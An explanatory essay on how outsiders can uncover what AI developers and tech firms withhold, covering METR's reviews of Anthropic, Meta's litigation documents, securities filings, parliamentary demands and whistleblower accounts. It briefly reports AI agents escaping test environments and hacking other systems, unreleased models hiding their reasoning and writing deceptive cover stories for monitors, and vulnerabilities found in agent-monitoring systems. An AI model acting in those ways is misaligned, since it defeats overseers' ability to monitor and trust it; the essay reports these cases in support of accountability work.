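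METR staff can run their own tests inside a company instead of relying on its written account. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which they looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that after the OpenAI exercise, the company said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. An outside tester who finds a flaw knows when the company learned of it, which someone re-testing a released model usually can't establish.

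### A review by the company's own model

Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the August report with much broader access than METR had for its October review. The Next Web reports that Anthropic let the model search internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked it about misstatements and excessive redactions as well as omissions. The review took 24 minutes, and its text opens with an acknowledgment of the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review Anthropic's assessment of Claude models.

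This conflict is worse than a human contractor's. Anthropic trained the model, chose its instructions and decided whether to publish the result. It could also have run the same review many times and published the mildest version, and readers would have no way to tell. The report was about whether models like this one might secretly work against people, so nobody could take the model's honesty for granted.

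Even so, the objection to the fully redacted incident is useful evidence, because readers learned from it that the incident existed and was unusually informative. Anthropic published the objection against its own apparent interest. The absence of further objections is much weaker evidence, since a model can search an enormous archive in 24 minutes and still miss a result that staff discussed in person or described in unexpected words. That absence would be more convincing if METR or another outsider chose the instructions, ran the search several times and kept all the results.

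### What a redaction statement leaves out

Four companies gave METR access to internal models and private evidence at the same time for the Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to backlist's repost of METR's announcement, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies did not have editorial control over the public report.

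Under this arrangement, facts can be removed without changing METR's conclusions, and readers may not always notice. The redaction statement covers only information that METR considered important to its conclusions, so METR need not flag other removals, even those that would matter to an outsider with a different question. For instance, a figure that made no difference to the overall risk might still show that a company had broken a promise.

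A reviewer may also drop an unflattering claim if the company won't release the evidence for it. That can be the responsible choice, since readers couldn't check the accusation and the company couldn't answer it in public. But the claim is then removed before anyone redacts it, so no redaction marks the omission. Likewise, if a fifth company had joined the study and pulled out after seeing its private report, the published version might have looked the same.

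Reviewers could close some of these gaps by naming the participating companies at the start and publishing the questions they plan to investigate. Readers could then see if a company withdrew, as they can when a drug company registers a trial and never publishes the results. Reviewers could also publish a count of all redactions, including minor ones, without describing them.

### Whether METR is independent

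Critics have doubted METR's independence ever since it was part of the Alignment Research Center. In 2023 one noted that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, appeared to have recommended about $1.5 million for the centre in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

METR's more recent ties are directly with the developers. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens (units of AI use that customers normally pay for). According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed in November that one member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

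That last pressure is probably the most serious. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR can do without Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission to examine the company's internal data. A reviewer in this position has a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody asks it to. Secrecy makes the softening hard to detect. Even some of METR's own experts may be unable to check a colleague's judgment, because the strictest of the six confidentiality levels in METR (2026) limits information to particular staff.

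However, METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November work. In August it reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it is unlikely to need free tokens to keep operating. It has also published criticism that a reviewer beholden to Anthropic would probably have avoided, including that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate in May, that its monitoring looked weaker in private in October, and that it might already have crossed a threshold in November.

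METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but the risk may really have been low, so its agreement is weak evidence of bias unless other experts with the same access would have disagreed. So far, outsiders have few other reviews to compare with METR's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. If two teams examined the same private evidence without consulting each other, outsiders would have a much better test of bias than METR's reputation.

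Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. In Cotra's view, if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to hire friendly ones. Cotra cites METR's report on its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. Cotra thinks careful readers of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as Cotra could, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

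The November assessment falls well short of that standard because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that mattered. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting any report at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed. Unlike METR's access, a subpoena would not depend on the company's consent.

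## Court records, securities filings and answers to legislators

US courts routinely order companies to hand over internal documents. So far, these documents have revealed much more about social media companies than about AI developers, whose cases are newer. Outsiders can also learn from what a company tells investors or legislators, because a false statement to either can bring heavier penalties than a misleading system card.

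### From a company's files to the public

In a US civil case, the plaintiffs' lawyers send the company a written request for categories of documents, such as every report on a certain study. The two sides then negotiate whose files the company must search, for which dates and with which search terms. A broad request may turn up a study that the plaintiffs had never heard of, but a company will find it harder to resist a request that names a specific study. For example, a lawyer could work out what to request from Anthropic by reading METR's list of the evidence it saw but could not describe.

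The company hands over what the search finds, except confidential communications with its lawyers, which it lists in a log. The public sees almost none of this at first. The judge normally issues a protective order that lets the company mark documents as confidential, and only the lawyers, their experts, the court and a few others may read those documents. The other side's lawyers can also question the company's staff under oath in depositions, usually in private.

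A document is more likely to become public once a lawyer quotes it in a court filing. The lawyer files the passage under seal or blacks it out, and the judge decides whether it should stay secret. In California's federal courts, a company generally needs "compelling reasons" to keep material sealed if it bears on the merits of the case, and embarrassment isn't one. But the judge may unseal the filing and leave the documents it quotes sealed, so the public can read only the sentences the lawyer chose. Often a whole document becomes public only when a lawyer shows it to a jury as a trial exhibit.

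Most cases settle before trial, and protective orders commonly require the lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents afterwards. A company with damaging files therefore has a reason to settle, but so does a company that only wants to avoid legal fees and an unpredictable jury.

Some documents never reach the plaintiffs. Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), a campaign group's account of one trial, reports that lawyers challenged the head of Instagram about Meta's practice of deleting documents. A lawyer's question does not prove that Meta deleted anything relevant. Companies can also argue that research is legally privileged because their lawyers were involved. Sattizahn, a former Meta safety researcher, testified that a company lawyer was present "at every single stage of research" and had the final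 word on it, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. A lawyer's presence does not make a study privileged, but a dispute over privilege can delay the plaintiffs' access to it.

### Project Mercury

In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta researchers and the survey company Nielsen examined what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. If researchers choose at random who stops, a study like this can provide evidence of cause and effect, which an ordinary survey seldom can.

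The public learned of Mercury in November 2025 from a filing by Motley Rice, a law firm representing school districts that were suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The lawyers had obtained Meta's documents through discovery. They alleged that Meta had called off further work instead of publishing the result, which it had dismissed internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. They quoted one researcher who insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

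Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations. In a fuller reply reported by LegalReader, Meta called the study a pilot that had failed to overcome expectation effects. Researchers can't hide from participants that they have given up Facebook, so those who already believe it is bad for them may report feeling better whatever its real effect. The internal remark about the media narrative may have been a version of the same objection, since news coverage could have shaped what participants expected.

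The public evidence on Mercury therefore came from several people with different interests:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| People felt better after a week without Facebook | Meta's internal documents, as the plaintiffs quoted them |
| The study showed a causal effect on social comparison | A Meta researcher's message, as the plaintiffs quoted it |
| Meta buried the result because it was unfavourable | The plaintiffs' lawyers |
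| Meta stopped because the method was flawed | Meta's spokesman, after the filing |

The quotations are good evidence that Meta had the result and that at least one researcher believed it, but much weaker evidence of why the work stopped. Expectation effects are a real problem, but Meta's researchers could have foreseen them when they designed the study. It would help to know whether anyone at Meta raised this objection before seeing the results, whether the company accepted studies with the same weakness when the findings were favourable, and, if staff proposed a better design, why it was turned down.

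The lawyers also concluded from Mercury that Meta had lied when it told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. But the published description of Mercury doesn't mention teenage girls, and a week of self-reported moods would not have measured the harm to them. Meta's answer could have been literally true while leaving out a result that Congress would have wanted to know.

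When the story broke, outsiders could not check the quotations against the originals because the documents were not public. Meta had filed a motion to strike them, though Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. But a protective order does not normally stop a company from publishing its own files, so Meta could have released the study with its criticisms attached. The study's existence was already public, which made Meta's failure to release it more suspicious than ordinary silence. Meta may also have feared that releasing one document would make it harder to keep others sealed.

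### Verdicts and settlements

The social media suits have since produced two verdicts against Meta and at least two mid-trial settlements. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of its apps' harm to mental health and returned a $375 million verdict, and a judge later added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. She was awarded $6 million, according to Fortune (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

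The states' case reached a federal jury in Oakland, California, where lawyers questioned Instagram's director of product design about internal chats and documents. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta settled before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could give his expected testimony (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October, Meta settled with a teenager during another trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

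Of these cases, New Mexico's verdict comes closest to an official finding that Meta withheld bad news. The jury heard both sides, whereas readers of the Mercury filing had heard mainly one. But the verdict covers Meta's conduct in general and doesn't settle why Mercury ended. Readers can learn even less about that from the settlements. A company might pay $17 billion because its files are damning, or because it thinks a jury might award far more whatever the files contain.

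Different juries also hear different evidence. Sattizahn testified in New Mexico but not in Los Angeles, where the judge had limited what he could say. In Tennessee's own case, another former researcher told jurors in August that Meta had unethically suppressed and interfered with internal research (Xu Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*).

The gabapentin lawsuits made enough documents public for outsiders to check a whole group of trials. For Mercury, the public has mostly had to rely on a few sentences that lawyers picked.

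### How much a damning message proves

Some of the most quotable evidence against Meta comes from staff chats. Jurors in Tennessee saw a message in which a researcher named Wynter complained that it felt like being in "a tobacco company strategy meeting". Wynter said in a deposition that the message was meant to guilt a manager into providing engineers for a study of how to reduce harmful content, according to MLex (2026). Another researcher, Shayli Jimenez, had written that "IG [Instagram] is a drug". Jimenez testified that this was sarcasm, according to Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*, which cites Politico.

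Employees have reasons to play down such remarks once their employer is in court. Wynter's explanation isn't entirely reassuring either, since it suggests that a researcher had to shame a manager to get help with safety work. But lawyers can find remarks like these at almost any large company. Suppose staff sent 20 million messages in the period a lawsuit covers, and one in 100,000 was a bitter joke about harming customers. The lawyers would have 200 jokes to choose from even if the company had hidden nothing. A company that did hide its research might have 400, but either number would be enough for a damaging filing. A reader who sees only the ten worst jokes would learn very little about whether the company hid its research.

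A dated test report is much better evidence, because a company would be unlikely to have a report of its model deceiving people in 15% of scenarios if it had never found the model doing so. The plaintiffs' lawyers still choose which report to show, and they may leave out a later report of a mistake in the test. The company has a strong reason to point out that omission, so a report is stronger evidence once the company has had a chance to dispute it and hasn't.

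Even the best documents usually arrive too late to affect the decisions they concern. The public learned about Mercury five years after the study. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a finding that took as long to emerge would describe a system nobody used any more, though it could still show how a company treats bad news.

### Lawsuits against AI developers

Lawsuits against AI developers have so far revealed more about how companies made decisions than about the results of particular tests. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company over its move away from its original nonprofit mission. In an October 2025 deposition, its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described a 52-page memo he had written for the board in 2023 that accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. Much of the memo's evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the chief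 technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked all of it with the people involved, which shows that an authentic internal document can still contain second-hand claims.

In a recorded deposition for the 2026 trial, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. This is one executive's account of a dispute with another. If it is right, someone tried to bypass a check or misunderstood the rules. It does not show that the model had failed a test, so it is not evidence that OpenAI withheld a finding.

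Families have also sued over deaths they link to chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers alleged that the company had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch ahead of Google, and that its moderation system had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm but no one had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

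Lawyers write a complaint before discovery begins, so its claims about a company's inner workings often come from news reports or former staff. The allegation about rushed testing was one such claim, since journalists had reported on the GPT-4o schedule in 2024. The family also had the conversations on Adam's phone, which show how the model behaved but not what OpenAI's tests had found. OpenAI filed fuller transcripts under seal with its answer to the complaint, so the public could not check either side's quotations in context.

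A lawsuit over a death may end before discovery reveals much. In January 2026, Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google agreed to settle several families' claims before any went to trial.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on a form called an S-1. If the statement contains a material falsehood, or omits a fact that investors need to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. SB 53, by contrast, excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

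Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026. In an amendment on 10 November, it stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Three months earlier, Anthropic had said in its public risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version it called a more than twofold speedup plausible.

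The two public statements don't strictly contradict each other. Since July, Anthropic has counted the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects a doubling of progress, and the August statement described the speed-up so far. Anthropic may have raised its expectations in the autumn as it saw what its newer models could do. It may also have decided that "not yet" was too risky to tell investors, especially since METR had published its own assessment five days before the amendment. The wording of the filing fits both explanations.

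Legal liability makes an S-1 more reliable than a blog post, but it also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because a warning protects them if something goes wrong. A sentence saying that AI "could" escape human control is therefore weak evidence that a company has seen any sign of it. Anthropic's statement about the threshold is more informative because it describes something the company believes has already happened. But Anthropic also had a reason to announce it, since rapid progress attracts investors as well as worrying safety reviewers.

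Outsiders can compare versions of a securities filing without relying on the developer's own archive, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, keeps every amendment in a public database. It also usually publishes its letters to the company after finishing its review, and these can show whether a regulator's question prompted a change. Developers that remain private don't have to make these filings.

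### Reports that only regulators see

Developers' reports to safety regulators also carry legal consequences, but outsiders have little access to them. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, and none filed under it appears to have become public.

The European Commission has also asked developers for information without publishing their answers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had already disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, so the Commission's interest doesn't indicate that it has found something they hid, though an investigation could reveal more.

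### The UK committee's request

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne would also have accepted another form of access to the redacted material, and wanted to know the basis for each redaction. The committee was already holding an inquiry into AI and had questioned staff from Anthropic and three other developers in October.

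In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. White repeated the company's earlier argument that the material could help its rivals, but did not go through the redactions one by one. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

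Outsiders can't tell from this candid concession whether the missing evidence is alarming, because a company that wanted to protect valuable research would have refused either way. The letter is more useful where White says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Critics of METR's methods now have to explain why the company, which has seen all the evidence, reached much the same view.

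Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in private. This request is harder to refuse on the grounds White gave, because rivals would learn nothing unless the committee published the material or someone leaked it.

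Anthropic has some reason to worry about that. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. When the head of a small software company that was suing Facebook visited London, the committee ordered him to hand them over. It then published about 250 pages of them, and Parliament's legal protections meant Facebook could do little about it. A company that shares secrets with a committee therefore relies mainly on its members' word.

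If Anthropic provides a copy, the committee could tell the public whether the redacted evidence is more worrying than the published report, without describing that evidence. Its members would probably need expert help to judge this. A second refusal would be somewhat more suspicious than the first, but fear of a leak would still be a plausible explanation.

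## Leaked documents and the accounts of current and former staff

Some of Anthropic's staff have already seen the evidence that Byrne's committee wants. At any developer, a few people know which tests the company ran, what the results were and who decided what to publish. Occasionally one of them talks to a journalist or a legislator, or hands over a document. Outsiders then have to decide how much to believe.

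### What outsiders can check

The table runs from the easiest source to check to the hardest:

| Source | What outsiders can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A document the company admits is genuine | The exact wording | Meta's rules for its chatbots |
| A named witness who took part in the events | The witness's job, notes and emails, and what colleagues remember | Testimony about research on Meta's headsets |
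| Several unnamed sources | Only what the journalist reveals about them | A report on unreleased AI models |
| One person's inference | The reasoning, if the person explains it | A former employee's view of OpenAI's culture |

The order is only a starting point. A witness who ran a test knows far more about the result than a colleague who heard about it secondhand, even if both give their names. What people gain or risk by talking also matters. Someone who gives evidence under oath could be prosecuted for lying, while someone who has joined a rival may want to make a former employer look bad. A dated record, such as an email sent the same week, is stronger evidence than a recollection three years later.

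The company's reply is evidence too. If a spokesperson complains that critics have taken a document out of context, the company has conceded that it exists. A flat denial of a specific fact is stronger evidence, because a leaked email could later expose it as a lie. "No comment" means very little, since many companies say it about everything.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to give false medical information, according to the story as carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

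Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples about children erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its policy inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to provide the new version.

Meta therefore accepted the fact and disputed only its meaning. The document lists legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist among its approvers, which makes it hard to believe that the passages were a mistake. But people who approve 200 pages of rules may not have read every example. The timing of the removal doesn't settle the matter either, since Meta might not have noticed the passages until Reuters asked, or might have been content with them until then.

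The leak revealed an embarrassing rule rather than a bad test result, so readers learned what Meta permitted but not how often its chatbots behaved that way. A later Reuters story came closer to revealing a withheld finding. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a November 2025 report by Horwitz on documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. These were the company's own unpublished figures, though they concerned advertising rather than an AI model. Stone said the revenue estimate was rough and included too much, but he again did not challenge the document itself.

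A leak can also help outsiders get more documents. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded that Meta preserve its records on the chatbot rules and hand over relevant files to Congress.

### Research on Meta's headsets

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual-reality headsets. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes studies he led from early 2022. In one, 44% of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Twenty-three percent of women reported verbal sexual advances, compared with 9% of men.

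Sattizahn testified that Meta then told him to present these harms as a problem for the whole industry, and that it removed questions about psychological harm from his later research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. If this is true, Meta avoided having a finding to withhold by not asking the questions, like the sender in disclosure theory who chooses not to learn.

The most serious allegation concerned an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said that strangers using the headsets had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother. PBS (2025), summarising a *Washington Post* report, says that Sattizahn's supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's specific allegations.

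Meta gave several answers, which Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, quotes and disputes:

| Meta's answer | Sattizahn's response |
|---|---|
| Privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without parental consent | The mother had consented, and the researchers had not questioned the younger child or recorded who he was |
| Meta had no blanket ban on research about under-13s | Nobody had said it did |
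| Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022 | The whistleblowers had done many of them, and their complaint was about lawyers distorting the results |
| Lawyers never edit results | Lawyers edited nearly every report he published inside Meta after 2021 |

A Meta spokeswoman also said the allegations were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Savage (2025) rejected that description in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*.

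In making the privacy argument, Meta does not deny that it deleted the recording. Privacy could justify the deletion if Sattizahn is wrong about the consent, which a signed form might settle. But it poorly explains leaving the allegations out of a written report, because researchers can describe what happened to a child without identifying the child. The figure of 180 studies is irrelevant if lawyers altered the findings. Only Meta's last answer directly contradicts Sattizahn, and anyone with drafts from before and after legal review could find out who is right.

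Sattizahn had direct knowledge of the interview, and six current and former researchers gave sworn declarations, along with thousands of pages of documents. His account of Meta's motives deserves more caution. He told senators that Meta consistently chose profit over safety and would never change unless Congress forced it to, and he was plainly arguing for new laws. An advocate can still describe a meeting accurately, but readers have better reason to trust his account of what his managers told him to do than his explanation of their reasons.

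### Unpublished research at DeepMind and OpenAI

After speaking to seven current and former researchers, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share papers that would help competitors or make its Gemini model look worse than others, according to Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025). Two people described a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and said that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

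One employee claimed more specifically that DeepMind had stopped research showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. The same person said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. This makes the source more believable, because someone who only wanted to embarrass DeepMind would probably have left it out. It also complicates the accusation, because a company that blocks bad news about both itself and a competitor may mainly want to avoid a quarrel. DeepMind told the newspaper that it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish, so it disputed the effect of the new rules more than their existence.

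Because of the embargo, outsiders should wait at least six months before drawing conclusions when DeepMind has published nothing on a topic it has presumably studied.

In December 2025, *WIRED* reported a similar complaint about OpenAI's economic research. The company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Two or more people left over the dispute. One of them, Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

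A farewell message is better evidence than an interview given later, because its readers knew the team and could have objected. But the published extract describes a tension and doesn't mention any study that OpenAI blocked. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the company replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. Outsiders can't tell from that reply whether it had held anything back. A forecast of job losses is also bad news about AI's effects in general, and outsiders can learn little from it about whether a particular model is safe.

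Staff at the same company can give accounts that seem to conflict. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, collects several accounts from OpenAI staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a current researcher, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing work mostly on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance when trying to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao had not felt such pressure but warned that colleagues' experiences might differ.

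The essay concludes that leading developers certainly keep some safety research to themselves, but its explanations are much more tentative. Writing a good paper takes time, and minor engineering improvements may not seem worth the effort. Two researchers at Anthropic said staff were largely free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. A former policy researcher at OpenAI gave a more worrying reason, saying it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. A company that held back problems until it had solutions would tend to delay the findings outsiders most need, even if nobody intended to hide them.

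### What two dozen unnamed sources can establish

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

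With this many sources, the story almost certainly doesn't come from one resentful employee. The companies' replies also suggest that the debate is real. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In their published replies, neither company denied that staff are worried.

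But the report doesn't identify a particular test or give a failure rate, so even a full set of internal documents might not prove it right or wrong. It is also unclear how much of the bad news the companies had withheld. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI had already admitted in its documentation that GPT-6 Astra, which it has released, is harder to monitor.

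Readers can't tell how independent the sources are, either. Suppose a claim about test results starts with a 10% chance of being true, and hearing it from one source triples the odds. Three sources who each saw the results would raise the chance to 75%, but three who heard about them at the same meeting would raise it only to 25%, because they are repeating a single account. The journalist may know how the sources learned of the results, but usually can't explain this without putting them at risk of being identified.

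Readers also can't work out how common the worry is. Two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, some of the sources worked elsewhere, and staff who see no problem have little reason to call a reporter. The sources' interests are mixed as well. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety, which reflects badly on their employers, but the claim that a company's secret models are extremely powerful can also please investors.

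A named insider's opinion of a company's culture is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for establishing what the company left unpublished. In October 2026, David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published an essay criticising its culture and calling for standards like those of the nuclear industry, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Readers know who is making the argument and can judge it for themselves. However, a company may have published all its test results or left some out, whether its culture is good or bad.

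### Who speaks and who stays silent

For years, OpenAI's contracts helped determine which former employees spoke. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Whistleblower laws didn't help much because they mostly protected people who reported crimes, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

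When OpenAI stopped enforcing its non-disparagement agreements, former staff could criticise the company but still had to keep its secrets. This may be why they often speak publicly about a company's priorities but rarely about unpublished tests. If an account contains no specific results, the speaker may not have seen any, or may not be free to describe them.

The people who leave are not a random sample of the staff. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of highly advanced AI, and that about 16 remained. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten of the 30 had believed the company was hiding bad results. If eight of those ten left, along with six of the other 20, then 57% of the leavers would have held that belief, compared with 33% of the original group and 13% of those who stayed. A journalist would overestimate how common the belief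 was by interviewing only former staff, and underestimate it by interviewing only current staff.

Many former staff also join competitors. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data compiled by Zeki and reported by Fortune (2026). Most of them may therefore have an interest in making DeepMind look bad, though some may have left because of the restrictions they describe. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists.

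Staff accounts are also limited by memory. Sattizahn testified in 2025 about events that began several years earlier. Some of the Danish trialists who wrongly told Chan and colleagues that they had no unpublished outcomes may have forgotten them. An honest witness can confuse two versions of a model or remember a preliminary result as the final one.

Current employees have the most recent knowledge, but they also risk the most by sharing it. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According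 to Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the firings were fair. None of the three is reported to have said that the company was hiding a particular test result. The firings matter here mainly because of their effect on other employees. The researchers feared that colleagues would become less willing to disagree openly. Whatever the real reason for the firings, employees who saw them may also be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

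### How many claims documents have confirmed

The staff accounts described here contain five claims specific enough for a document to confirm or refute. So far, publicly available documents have clearly confirmed one of them. Agreements published by journalists show that OpenAI used former employees' shares to keep them from criticising it.

The files that the six researchers gave to Congress lend some support to Sattizahn's two main claims, about the German recording and the deleted survey questions, but the recording is gone. No document appears to have surfaced to support the other two claims, that DeepMind delays strategic papers by six months and that it stopped a paper because of what the paper showed about Gemini. None of the five has turned out to be false.

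Five well-known cases can't give a general rate of accuracy. The low number of confirmations is also weak evidence of whether the other claims are true, because the companies hold most of the relevant documents. If a court ordered them to hand over those documents, as happened with Meta's Project Mercury, the number of confirmations could change quickly.

### What the law protects

Staff now have more legal protection than when the 13 signed their letter. California's SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop employees from reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the law to the authorities, according to Mondaq. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a developer that breaks its own safety framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Employees whose job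 is to handle critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must brief the board on the reports every quarter.

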